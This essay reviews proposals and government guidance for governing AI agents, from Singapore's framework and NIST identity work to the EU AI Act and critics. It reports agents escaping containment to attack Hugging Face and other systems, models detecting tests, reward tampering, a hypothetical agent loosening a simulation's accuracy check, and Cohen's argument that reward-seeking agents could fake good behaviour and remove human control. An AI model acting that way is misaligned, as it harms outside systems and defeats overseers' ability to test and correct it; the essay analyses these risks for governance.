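These ways of dividing the field draw attention to different causes of the same failure. Suppose a company's agent, which needs only to buy groceries, buys an unwanted plane ticket. A manager with the World Economic Forum's record could look up who allowed the agent to spend money and how much it was allowed to spend. An engineer following the Singapore companion report would apply its first principle, least privilege, and ask why the agent was able to pay an airline. A lawyer who had read Raji and Bashir would ask who the agent's principal was.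 A researcher using the IAPS classes would see that alignment and control had both failed, but could not tell from the classes which would be cheaper to fix.

Raji and Bashir required peer review, which excluded 33 papers and reports and left 21. OpenAI's white paper is not among the 21, although they cite it elsewhere. They also write that, to their knowledge, nobody had reviewed the literature on governing agentic AI, but IAPS had done so the year before in a report without formal peer review. Think tanks and companies publish so much of the work in this field that peer review is a poor test of what is worth reading.

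The 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus made societal resilience a separate area because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. Companies have developed tools for responding to harm less than any other part of agent infrastructure.

### Four questions from 2025

IAPS ended its guide with a list of open questions, starting with how to evaluate agents' performance and risks as they become more autonomous. Researchers now routinely measure the length of tasks that agents can complete. Measuring risk has become harder because some models can detect when they are being tested. Apollo Research, a safety lab, concluded that its tests of Claude Opus 4.6 could not provide reliable evidence of whether the model was aligned, because its output so often included remarks that it was being evaluated.

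Work on which interventions to use has progressed further. The Singapore Consensus found that leading developers and cloud companies had independently adopted similar controls. OpenAI's Operator, for example, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it is on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some risky tasks.

Agreement on a list of controls doesn't show that they work. Anthropic and Perplexity warned the US standards agency NIST about approval fatigue in March 2026. Microsoft wanted only high-impact or uncertain actions to go to a human. One proposed solution is graduated autonomy, in which an agent needs fewer approvals as it builds a record of reliability. This makes sense, but someone still has to decide how good the record must be. A record built on small purchases would also be weak evidence of how the agent handles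 large ones.

IAPS also asked how to share the benefits of agents fairly. It mentioned both a basic income funded by AI companies' profits and schemes to guarantee everyone access to agents. There has been the least progress on this question. Anthropic's Project Deal suggests that access alone would not be enough, because the quality of the agent matters too.

The last of the four questions was what role agents should play in governance. IAPS suggested that they might act as monitors, mediators or enforcers. Companies already use AI for oversight without having settled the question. Claude Code's auto mode uses AI to approve actions, and developers use AI to automate parts of their own safety testing and oversight. The Singapore contributors warn that nobody has verified that the AI systems doing this work are aligned. They also worry that developers will understand less about how their own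 oversight works as they automate more of it.

### What the guides are good for

A guide helps a newcomer find the main proposals and see which problems have attracted little work. It is less useful for choosing between proposals, because it seldom includes their costs or measured effects. Reid and colleagues nevertheless list the IAPS guide as reputable guidance for organisations that govern agents, alongside Singapore's framework for agentic AI and advice from the Five Eyes countries' cybersecurity agencies. IAPS wrote that most of the interventions in its guide were largely untested and needed more work before anyone could implement them. A company planning to deploy an agent next month would get more practical help from the World Economic Forum.

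Guides can also spread mistakes, because many people read them instead of the original research. IAPS wrote that two self-driving cars with different driving rules crashed in 77.5% of simulations, but in the experiment by Hammond and colleagues, that figure was how often two language models failed to clear a path for an ambulance. The experiment still supports the general point about coordination.

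### Who sets the questions

The guides agree partly because the same people contributed to several of them. Alan Chan is the lead author of the papers on visibility, IDs and infrastructure that supply many of the interventions IAPS lists. IAPS thanks Chan and Cullen O'Keefe for feedback on its guide, which also includes O'Keefe's proposal for law-following agents. O'Keefe also co-wrote OpenAI's white paper. Chan and an IAPS researcher both contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus.

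This is normal in a young field, and IAPS sensibly asked the people who know the proposals best to check its descriptions. But when several guides recommend agent identifiers, readers shouldn't count those recommendations as independent.

Some funders are also authors. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced up to $10 million for research on the safety of interacting agents. Its partners were Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, with support from Google.org. Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* invited independent and academic researchers to apply for up to $300,000 or up to $1 million. The full $10 million would fund ten grants of $1 million or 33 of $300,000, which is a lot for a field this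 size.

According to Technion's *Schmidt Sciences* (2026), three papers inspired the funding call, and the first is by Google DeepMind. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* cites the report by Hammond and colleagues, which the foundation published, to explain why the research is needed. So two of the funders helped define the problem they are now paying others to study.

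The problem is real, and nothing suggests that the funders want particular answers, but other questions could go unstudied. The call is for technical research, so anyone studying who should compensate the victims of agents' mistakes would probably need to find money elsewhere. Raji and Bashir point out that the debate about agents as delegates relies almost entirely on the common law, which leaves out the civil law used in much of Europe and Latin America. They also want more researchers and policymakers from outside the Global North to take part.

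Funders could reduce this risk by setting aside some money for questions proposed by people who don't build or study agents. For example, the volunteer who refused the malicious code in the AI Security Institute's test might want to know how a small software project can cope with large numbers of submissions from agents.

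## Which proposals governments have taken up

Governments have started to publish guidance on AI agents, and much of it resembles the proposals covered so far. The best evidence that officials used a proposal is a citation. If an official text contains the same idea without citing anyone, officials may have read the proposal or heard the idea second-hand, or both texts may draw on older practice in computer security.

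Some resemblances between government documents and earlier proposals may be coincidence. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper for the US standards agency NIST, describes agents as systems that act "with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals". OpenAI's 2023 white paper had defined them as systems that can pursue complex goals with limited direct supervision. But by 2026 so many people described agents this way that the similarity is very weak evidence of OpenAI's influence.

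### Singapore's framework

Singapore launched the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), developed by its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), at Davos on 22 January. In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the responsible ministry, MDDI, calls it the world's first comprehensive guide of its kind for businesses. Raji and Bashir found no other official framework dedicated to agents when they wrote their review.

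Companies can choose whether to follow it, but they remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. The framework is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build them or buy them, and it has four dimensions:

- Assess and limit risks in advance, by choosing suitable tasks and restricting what the agent can reach.
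- Make people meaningfully accountable, by dividing responsibilities and requiring approval at important points.
- Use technical controls, including tests before launch, a gradual rollout and monitoring afterwards.
- Help users act responsibly, by telling them what the agent can do and training those who work with it.

All seven of OpenAI's 2023 practices have some counterpart in the framework.

| OpenAI's practice | Singapore's counterpart | Main difference |
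|---|---|---|
| Evaluating suitability | Weigh the likelihood and impact of errors, then test whole workflows | Also covers tests of several agents together |
| Constraints and approvals | Minimum access, with approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions | Organisations also audit the people who approve |
| Default behaviours | Prompt the agent to check its plan and ask for clarification | Nothing on how developers should train models |
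| Legibility | Log the agent's plan and reasoning for the user to check | Very similar |
| Automatic monitoring | Alerts, detection of unusual behaviour, and agents that watch other agents | Matches the response to the seriousness of the alert |
| Attributability | A unique identity, which may be tied to a user, a department or a supervising agent | Mainly helps the organisation, not outsiders |
| Interruptibility | Procedures for taking an agent offline, with fallbacks | No rule that a shutdown should extend to sub-agents |

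Even so, IMDA cites neither the white paper nor Chan and colleagues' work on visibility and infrastructure. Testing software and limiting its access were standard practice long before 2023, so officials could easily have come up with much of this without OpenAI.

Some other proposals do have a documented influence. The framework cites the World Economic Forum's guide for the distinction between what an agent may do and how freely it decides. For its scale of human involvement, which runs from approving every step to reviewing actions afterwards, it refers to a paper on levels of autonomy from the Knight First Amendment Institute. For identity, it refers readers to a white paper from the OpenID Foundation, which maintains the login standard OpenID Connect. That paper's first author, Tobin South, also led the work on authenticated delegation described earlier, so those ideas probably reached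 Singapore indirectly. Much of the rest of the reading list comes from technology companies and consultancies.

The framework does more than OpenAI did to prevent careless approvals. IMDA recommends keeping requests short, letting people edit a plan as well as accept or reject it, training them to spot common failures, and regularly auditing how well they do. It also recommends that an agent ask for approval when its behaviour is unusual, for instance when it picks a delivery route twice as long as the median.

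Suppose a company's catering agent tries to buy a plane ticket. Someone should be asked to approve the purchase, both because the framework lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need approval and because a flight is an unusual purchase for a caterer. Routine orders for flour are also payments, so they may need approval too. The framework lets users set a threshold below which the agent can buy without asking, which helps, but it gives no evidence on how well audits prevent careless approvals.

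On identity, IMDA suggests that users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. This only partly solves the problem Elsayed and Jones found with shared agents, because an employee with access to patient records can follow the rule and a colleague without access can still see the records by borrowing the agent. IMDA acknowledges that current systems do not work well when one agent serves several people with different permissions.

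Like the white paper, the framework places most of the work on deployers. They should check whether their contracts with model developers and other suppliers cover security, performance and data protection, and reconsider the project if the gaps are too large. A small shop, unlike a bank, will probably have to accept whatever terms the supplier offers.

IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May. The new version draws on feedback from more than 60 companies and adds case studies involving PwC, Tencent, Workday and Google, according to MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026). Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that the new material covers systems of several agents, third-party agents and people's tendency to trust automation too much. The case studies should make the advice easier to apply. They are weaker evidence that the advice works, because IMDA had asked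 organisations for examples of good practice, and few companies would submit examples of failure.

### NIST's work on agent identity

In the United States, NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes three strands of work: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. Its aims are commercial as well as protective and include "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". Any guidelines will be voluntary, according to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026).

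The concept paper by Booth and colleagues had been open for comment since 5 February. It proposes a project to show how companies can apply existing identity standards to agents. Suppose an employee asks an agent to release a new version of the company's app. With the standards that the paper lists, this might work as follows:

1. SPIFFE, a framework for identifying running software, gives the agent a cryptographic identity of its own.
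2. OAuth issues a token that lets the agent use the release system on the employee's behalf, but not the payroll.
3. The release system logs the action under the agent's identity and links it to the employee.
4. SCIM, a standard for managing accounts across systems, removes the agent's identity when the work is finished.

This closely resembles the identifiers, logs and delegated permissions in the academic proposals, but Booth and colleagues cite only technical standards and NIST's own guidance. They also leave many of the hard questions to commenters, including whether an agent's identity should last for one task or be permanent, how an organisation can keep logs that nobody can alter, and how it can give an agent the minimum access when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need.

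The NIST project differs most from Chan and colleagues' proposal in scope. It covers agents inside organisations, where staff can see and control them, and may address outside agents from untrusted sources later. It would therefore not help a bank that receives a transfer from a scammer's agent, or police who receive a false tip. Starting with the easier part of the problem is sensible for an engineering project, but Chan and colleagues proposed identifiers largely to help outsiders such as these.

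The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In August the project's team used them in a blog post, NIST's *Back to the Future*, which argues that companies deploying agents are repeating old security mistakes. For instance, people share their passwords with agents or give them keys that never expire. An agent may exist for only a few minutes, but someone who finds its key in a log a year later may still be able to use it.

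The post also warns against relying too much on human approval. Attackers sometimes send people login prompts until they accept one, and users can similarly get used to accepting requests from an agent that asks too often. Consumers' agents are harder to manage because a business has little control over their identity and may be unable to tell them from people. NIST concludes that the secure option has to be the easy one, or people will keep sharing passwords.

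NIST finalised its guidelines on protecting access tokens in September (NIST, 2026), and a second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed in October. But the project itself had made little progress by late 2026. *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project page of NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), summarises the comments and invites more on a rolling basis. The centre still describes the project as a potential one and has not yet produced the practical guide planned as the main result. Nine months is not long for a standards body, although the use of agents grew quickly in that time.

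### Guidance on incidents, and smaller steps

US agencies moved faster on agents that escape control. In October, three months after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked real systems, NIST, CISA (the government's civilian cybersecurity agency) and the National Security Agency published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The current administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence", whatever its capability.

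The practices cover incidents from preparation to reporting. Developers should limit agents' access to networks, tell them clearly what is out of bounds, and build ways to stop them quickly. They should also assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the setup, as happened in the summer. After an incident, developers should keep evidence, check the containment before restarting, contact those affected and notify the government.

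NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that breach its operator's limits. Their examples include unauthorised payments and messages to outsiders, so the false tip to the Philadelphia police might qualify. An agent hijacked by planted text would not qualify, because the agencies count that text as an instruction, so companies would have to handle prompt injection under their ordinary security procedures. The agencies also define near-misses, which brings the guidance closer to the aviation-style incident reporting that Chan and colleagues proposed, though again there is no sign that the idea came from them.

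Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The criticism has some merit. Developers are supposed to coordinate with affected parties and set up a channel for outsiders' reports, but the ten practices don't include compensation, and because they are voluntary, victims can't make developers follow them.

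The US intelligence agencies want identities for the AI agents on their own networks. In August their chief information officer, Doug Cossa, suggested that agents may need digital birth certificates, according to Breaking Defense's *Agentic AI turning Zero Trust cybersecurity ‘on its head’* (2026). Under "zero trust", the agencies' usual approach to security, every user and device has to keep proving that it should have access. Cossa was concerned that agents work in almost the opposite way, because they receive everything they need to work independently. The government had no common system for identifying agents across agencies, but Cossa's office planned to begin pilots in the autumn, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

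China also plans a unified identity system for agents, which resembles the proposals for agent identifiers. But China already requires people to register with online services under their real names, so it could have arrived at the plan by extending that policy to software, without drawing on a foreign paper.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, affects agents less directly. Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. Those standards could cover how companies contain and monitor their own agents. However, the commitments are voluntary, and those reported do not include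 identifiers for agents or any way to reverse their actions.

### Why the EU AI Act fits agents poorly

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but the European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. It sets rules for general-purpose models and for AI systems, with the strictest rules for systems it classes as high-risk. *Regulating AI Agents*, by Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, argues that this structure rests on three assumptions that hold less well for agents: that a system has clear boundaries when it goes on sale, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company's role is distinct.

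Most agents count as AI systems, but many will not be high-risk. The high-risk category covers products and safety components under certain EU safety laws, and systems intended for use in one of eight areas, including education, justice and employment. An agent sold for screening job applicants is high-risk. A general-purpose assistant that handles email may not be, even if a manager asks it to pick job candidates from the inbox.

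Under the Act, a company that uses a general system for a high-risk purpose can take on the provider's duties. The manager's employer might then have to test and document a system that it didn't build and can't inspect. It might not notice that its duties had changed, because the manager may have asked the system only for help with a full inbox.

The Act's performance standards are also a poor match for agents. *Regulating AI Agents* opens with an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran an office vending machine for a month. It sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to employees who asked. A later version at the Wall Street Journal lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. Any one discount might have been reasonable, and the failure became clear only over the whole run. The Act's requirements for accuracy, consistency and robustness are better suited to systems that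 produce separate outputs than to ones that run a business. Gardhouse and colleagues think robustness comes closest to what matters but note that it is hard to achieve in agents.

They find similar gaps elsewhere in the Act. It requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but agents are useful mainly because they can work without supervision. It does little to address deliberate misuse, although the code of practice for general-purpose models includes much more extensive measures. National authorities and the EU's AI Office share enforcement, so an agent and the model inside it can fall under different regulators, and both regulators may have too few technical staff.

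Some of the EU AI Act's requirements do suit agents. High-risk agents will have to keep automatic logs, and the people overseeing these agents must be able to stop them. These are the strongest official versions of two of the ideas proposed for agents, and they apply to companies outside Europe whose systems are used there. They can't have come from the proposals for agents, because the Commission included both in its 2021 draft, more than two years before OpenAI's white paper. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

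### Where each idea has ended up

The table brings these texts together. "October practices" are those of NIST, NSA and CISA.

| Idea | Where it appears | Link to the proposals | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Singapore's framework, NIST's concept paper, US intelligence pilots, China's plan | Same idea; Singapore cites related work | Not in Singapore's or NIST's texts |
| Logs | Singapore's framework, concept paper, October practices, EU AI Act | Same idea, but the EU rule is older | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems in the EU, from December 2027 at the earliest |
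| Human approval | Singapore's framework; the EU AI Act requires oversight, not approval of each action | Singapore cites work on levels of autonomy | EU oversight duty only, on the same dates |
| Shutdown | Singapore's framework, October practices, EU AI Act | Possibly coincidence, since security teams already do this | EU high-risk systems, on the same dates |
| Certification | No certificates for individual agents; the EU AI Act requires assessments of high-risk systems | Probably coincidence, since the EU adapted its product safety rules | EU high-risk systems, on the same dates |
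| Rollbacks | Singapore's framework treats reversibility as a risk factor; October practices mention clean recovery points | Possibly coincidence, since backups are ordinary practice | No |
| Sandbox economies | None of these texts | None | No |

The EU also has "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies test AI under a regulator's supervision. Tomašev and colleagues also use the word "sandbox" for the agent markets they propose, but the two ideas are unrelated.

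### Why identity spread and rollbacks did not

Proposals for agent identity have industry support. The OpenID Foundation answered NIST's request for information on agent security in March (*OIDF responds to NIST on AI agent security*, 2026). Companies also commented on the concept paper, including SpruceID, which describes its experience building digital identity systems in *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026). The password company 1Password also responded while developing its own design for agent identity (DePriest, Wang and Malnick, *NIST and AI agents*, 2026).

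These companies know the subject well, and they also stand to sell more if every agent needs credentials. NIST had already chosen identity when it asked for comments, so the companies' comments can't explain that choice, but they may well shape the details. People harmed by strangers' agents have no comparable trade body to comment on their behalf.

Existing standards probably influence which proposals governments take up more than lobbying does. NIST could begin with OAuth and SPIFFE because companies already use them to control access to their systems. McConvey (2026), in *Agents are going rogue, and it’s up to the identity sector*, reports similar efforts to extend existing work by the FIDO Alliance, which sets standards for logging in without passwords, and GLEIF, which oversees identifiers for companies. Logs and shutdown procedures also fit into ordinary security work. The drawback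 is that governments end up adopting the parts of each proposal that existing standards already cover, mostly those dealing with known agents inside one organisation.

Certification has no similar starting point, because certifiers can still vouch only for narrow facts about an agent. The EU's assessments avoid some of this difficulty by checking a system against listed requirements for a stated purpose, but a general-purpose agent has no stated purpose.

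Rollbacks are clear enough, but sellers have little reason to pay for them. Singapore can advise a company to take care with irreversible actions because the company benefits, but voluntary guidance can't make an airline bear the cost of someone else's error. Sandbox economies would require still more, since an agency would have to design and run a market and persuade businesses to trade there before anyone had shown that it worked.

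A government that wanted rollbacks could start by letting customers dispute purchases that exceed a spending limit the seller was able to check, just as they can already dispute fraudulent card charges. The seller would then pay only for ignoring a limit, which is easier to justify than making it pay for every mistake by an agent.

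## The case against agent governance proposals

Governments have mostly adopted the proposals that fit existing practice. Some critics think even that is too much, while others think it is far too little. They object that some agents should never exist, that agents don't need their own rules, that rules should apply to actions or institutions instead, or that compliance will burden small companies without changing what criminals do.

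### Agents that should not exist

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, accept many kinds of agent but want developers to stop short of full autonomy. They sort AI systems into five levels by how much the model decides.

| Level | What the model decides | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Everything |
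| Router | Which of several set paths the program takes | What happens on each path |
| Tool call | How to carry out a step, including the tool and its inputs | Which functions the program performs |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, when and how, and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing |

"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" draws on claims about agents from research, industry surveys and news reports to examine how rising autonomy would affect 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. At the first four of the paper's five levels of autonomy, the developer controls which code an agent can use and can, for instance, block it from contacting outsiders. At the fifth, a fully autonomous agent writes its own code, which can create security holes the developer didn't foresee. The paper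 concludes, "We find no clear benefit of fully autonomous AI agents." To show the value of human oversight, it cites a false alarm in 1980, when US computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems.

This is a reading of the literature, and it doesn't measure how much harm agents do at each level. It has also been hard to keep agents below full autonomy. Codex and Claude Code write and run new code all day, which would put them in the bottom row. Mitchell and colleagues also give a narrower definition, under which a fully autonomous agent runs its own code "beyond predefined constraints". A coding agent in a working sandbox would then be only semi-autonomous, a level they accept. But the ban would depend on whether the sandbox works, so enforcing it would require much of what the governance proposals cover. OpenAI's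 agents became fully autonomous by this definition in July, when they broke into Hugging Face.

The line misses other harms altogether. An agent with a credit card can buy an unwanted plane ticket without writing any code.

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) proposes banning a different class of system, long-term planning agents (LTPAs), which are designed to prefer whichever plan best serves their goal over a long period. It states, "Developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable LTPAs," and calls for governments to strictly control the resources needed to build them.

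The main example is an agent trained to maximise a reward, and Michael Cohen explained the reasoning on the Center for AI Policy Podcast. A sufficiently capable agent could get the most reward by taking control of whatever supplies it. Because people could still switch the agent off or take the reward away, it would have a reason to remove them. The argument assumes that the agent understands the world at least as well as people do, that it can't rule out gaining from control of its reward, that it wouldn't lose too much by experimenting, and that a takeover is possible.

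Cohen thinks testing can't settle whether such an agent is safe. Giving it a real opportunity to escape is too dangerous, and a fake one works only until the agent recognises it. After that, an agent that wants to be released has a reason to behave well during tests. Years of reassuring results from weaker agents would be little evidence about the first agent able to recognise a fake opportunity.

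Some of the evidence since 2024 supports Cohen. Models sometimes detect that researchers are testing them, and the model that Anthropic trained in environments that rewarded cheating later tampered with its own reward in simulations. But Cohen's argument predicts that an agent will behave well when it suspects a test, and Mythos 5 attacked real targets while reasoning that they were simulated. Nothing in the published accounts of the 2026 incidents suggests that an agent tried to end human control permanently.

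To enforce a ban, Cohen would have regulators list dangerous capabilities and estimate how much computing power it takes to train an agent that has them. Systems that purely imitate people would be exempt. Cohen admits that the ban would also stop some harmless systems, and would relax it as the science improves. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) offers a substitute for the banned agents, a "Scientist AI" that explains observations and answers questions but doesn't act, and that could also serve as a guardrail on other agents.

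The best reply to both papers is that most of today's agents would remain in use under a ban and would still need rules. Noam Kolt and Gillian Hadfield evidently see no conflict between a ban and such rules, since both signed the *Science* article and have also written about governing ordinary agents. A regulator enforcing a ban would also need visibility into who is building what.

### Whether agents need rules of their own

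The word "agent" is hard to base a law on. Mitchell and colleagues found companies using it for everything from systems that respond to a single prompt to ones that handle customer support over many steps. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research centre, warns that rules for specific technologies can forbid useful things and still miss harmful ones. For example, a rule for software that acts with little supervision might cover a program that pays a company's rent every month, but not a chatbot that persuades someone to make a bad investment.

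Others think existing law is enough. *Agentic AI Is New—But We Already Have the Tools to Regulate It*, from the law firm Perkins Coie, calls it "a fool's errand" to write new bodies of law for every step forward in AI. Erica Finkle, Meta's AI policy director, argued on a panel that consumer protection law, contracts and industry-specific rules can already guide the use of agents, TechTarget reported. Meta has an interest in that view because it now has its own agent, Muse. Thierer's *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* proposes a pause on new AI rules. The Washington Examiner's *Don’t fear agentic AI. Fear Congress doing nothing about it* objects to "premature rules for a technology that is still taking shape", although it wants Congress to start consulting experts now.

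Desai and Riedl (2025), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, make the most detailed case. They write that AI agents "are fundamentally software", so the best controls are those that already work on software. An agent usually reaches another company's systems through an API, and that company decides what the API allows. Online shops have also long had ways to verify buyers and payments remotely. Desai and Riedl would use agency law mainly as a list of problems for developers to prevent, such as conflicts of interest.

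Desai and Riedl also want agents to explain some decisions before acting. Suppose a user asks an agent to deliver an urgent document to an office by the next morning, and the agent picks a courier that charges $150. If the agent first explains that it chose the most expensive service because the request was urgent and set no price limit, the user can set one. This is close to what OpenAI's white paper called legibility, so they disagree less with the governance proposals than their criticism suggests.

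The argument about APIs is weaker for agents that don't use APIs. Perplexity's Comet clicks through Amazon's ordinary website, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face exploited security flaws.

Courts have handled the simpler cases. Air Canada could not avoid responsibility for its chatbot's mistake, and Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that contracts signed by agents can be binding in the United States, which has had an electronic signature law since 2000. Maarten Herbosch, a legal scholar, thinks tort law needs only targeted changes. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, he would treat flawed training data as a manufacturing defect and borrow from medical malpractice law when it is hard to prove what caused a harm.

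Existing law has been less clear in harder cases. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the appeals court left open whether a user's permission is enough to let an agent access an online store. Many laws also assume that a person makes the decisions. The Regulatory Review points out that consumer law relies on buyers reading disclosures, which they may never see if an agent does the shopping. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on AI regulation in the UK, adds that people who deploy agents may neither know nor intend what those agents do. It concludes that the government may have to change the common law or give existing regulators wider powers.

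Some advocates of lighter regulation also find existing law inadequate. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, argues that laws written for people could slow commerce by agents, and wants regulators to update them. This position is hard to reconcile with the claim that current law already works.

A bill can avoid some problems of definition by covering only certain agents. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced in 2026, covers consumer-facing programs that use an AI model to plan, act and use tools on their own. It would require users to authorise these agents, let them limit or withdraw that permission, and require record-keeping. But the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the bill doesn't settle who pays when an agent goes beyond its permission. If a user asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets one far more expensive than expected, the user,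 the hotel, the booking platform or the agent's provider could bear the loss.

The case for relying on existing law is therefore strongest for liability, because courts can work out who should pay as cases arise. It is much weaker for identifiers and logs, because without them someone harmed by a stranger's agent may have a valid claim but no way to find out whom to sue.

### Where Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan stand

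Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan do not defend the current rules in their more recent position, although their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, might suggest that they think existing law is enough. The essay compared AI to electricity and the internet, and did not use "normal" to mean unimportant.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a new research organisation called STABL in November. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan divide views on AI by two questions: whether AI could transform society, and whether the speed at which people and organisations change will limit its effects. They answer yes to both. They criticise AI executives who ignore those limits, and say some of the industry's strongest critics make the same mistake by relying mainly on slowing AI down. They also criticise people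 who treat today's institutions as fixed and insist that technology fit around them.

None of their four main theses is about whether agents need special rules. They call for serious reform of institutions and a range of defences against AI risks, with resilience at the centre, and they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They are therefore unlikely to support Cohen's ban, and their position fits better with proposals for incident reporting and rollbacks. Kapoor also co-wrote the proposal for agent advocates, which calls for new regulation of platforms.

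### Checking the action instead of the agent

Regulators may not need to define an agent if they regulate what it does. In *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, Salfeld-Nebgen (2026) starts from how institutions treat doctors and judges. Institutions require evidence before a doctor can prescribe certain drugs, but they don't monitor the doctor's thoughts. Salfeld-Nebgen would likewise require evidence from AI agents before high-risk actions that are hard to undo, and leave them free to plan.

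Suppose an AI agent in a clinic decides that a patient needs a controlled drug. The agent has no power to issue the prescription itself. It has to do the following:

1. The agent tells a separate system, the hub, what it wants to prescribe. The hub gives the request a unique number and lists the evidence it needs.
2. The agent asks three independent services to check the patient's record, possible drug interactions and the prescriber's licence. Each service returns a digitally signed result that includes the request number and an expiry time.
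3. The hub checks the signatures, numbers and expiry times, and refuses the request if anything is missing.
4. The hub applies a fixed rule. For example, the patient must be an adult, the interaction check must be clear, and the licence must cover this type of drug.
5. If the request passes, the hub issues the prescription or gives the agent narrow permission to do so. It records the decision in a log that reveals any later changes.

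The agent can't forge the results because it doesn't have the services' signing keys. It also can't reuse last week's interaction check, because that check has a different request number. A monitor that reads only the agent's messages can't verify that the licence is valid, but the licensing service can.

The same checks could apply if a person made the request, so nobody would have to decide whether a program counts as an agent. But the clinic would still need to know who is responsible for the software. An AI agent presumably has no medical licence, so somebody has to link it to a licensed doctor.

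Salfeld-Nebgen has built a working prototype but gives no results from real clinics, and acknowledges the design's limits. A service can sign a false statement, and a licence can be revoked just after the check. An agent can also pursue a harmful goal through a series of permitted steps, just as a doctor can write a correct prescription for a bad reason. Someone has to decide in advance which actions need evidence, and could easily overlook one, such as sending the police a tip. The hub also doesn't protect against an agent that breaks into a system instead of asking permission.

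### Holding institutions to account

DeBardeleben (2026), of Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* that accountability belongs to the people and institutions that give agents their authority. One example in the paper is a physics simulation that keeps failing. A scientist could make it finish by loosening an accuracy check, but would risk their career if colleagues found out. An AI agent told to get the simulation running could do the same with nothing to lose.

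DeBardeleben argues that saying OpenAI's agent "went rogue" when it attacked Hugging Face "locates accountability in the wrong place". The agent kept pursuing the goal it had been given. OpenAI had told it to use advanced hacking techniques, weakened its refusals and relied on containment that failed. No human directed each of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face later reconstructed, but people had chosen the conditions that made them possible.

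A possible objection is that the law already holds companies responsible for their products, so nothing more is needed. DeBardeleben thinks this is partly right, but that liability comes too late unless the threat of a lawsuit leads to controls before the agent acts. The system that proposes an important action also should not be the only one to approve and audit it. A read-only assistant that summarises logs needs few of these controls, while an agent that can change a simulation and submit it needs many more.

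DeBardeleben also doubts that giving agents something to lose would help, as Arbel and colleagues hope their A-corps would. An agent with a strong interest in its own survival might hide its faults or resist being shut down.

This account suits laboratories and companies, which can decide formally who gets access to what. It is less useful for someone who installs OpenClaw at home and has to act as deployer, supervisor and auditor. OpenAI's reputation was also at stake in July, and that did not prevent the attack. Institutions may therefore need outside checks, including some of the records that agent governance proposals call for.

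### Who pays, and who ignores the rules

Compliance can cost a small company far more, relative to its size, than a large one. The International Center for Law & Economics describes the fixed costs of legal review and documentation as barriers to entry. In a hypothetical case, paperwork that costs $100,000 a year would take 10% of the revenue of a company that earns $1 million, but only 0.01% for one that earns $1 billion. Truth on the Market's *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (2026) warns that different rules in 50 states could together reduce competition. Both sources discuss AI regulation in general, so they are only indirect evidence about agents.

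The evidence on technical burdens is more specific. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) describes a system that checks each action before an agent takes it. The checks slow the agent down, each workload needs an additional program to handle identity, and the agent has to stop if the checking system fails. The same would happen at the clinic. If each of the three services worked 99.9% of the time and failed independently, about 3 in every 1,000 requests would fail because a service was down. But a company with few agents needs few additional programs, so these burdens probably fall more evenly on companies than legal fees do.

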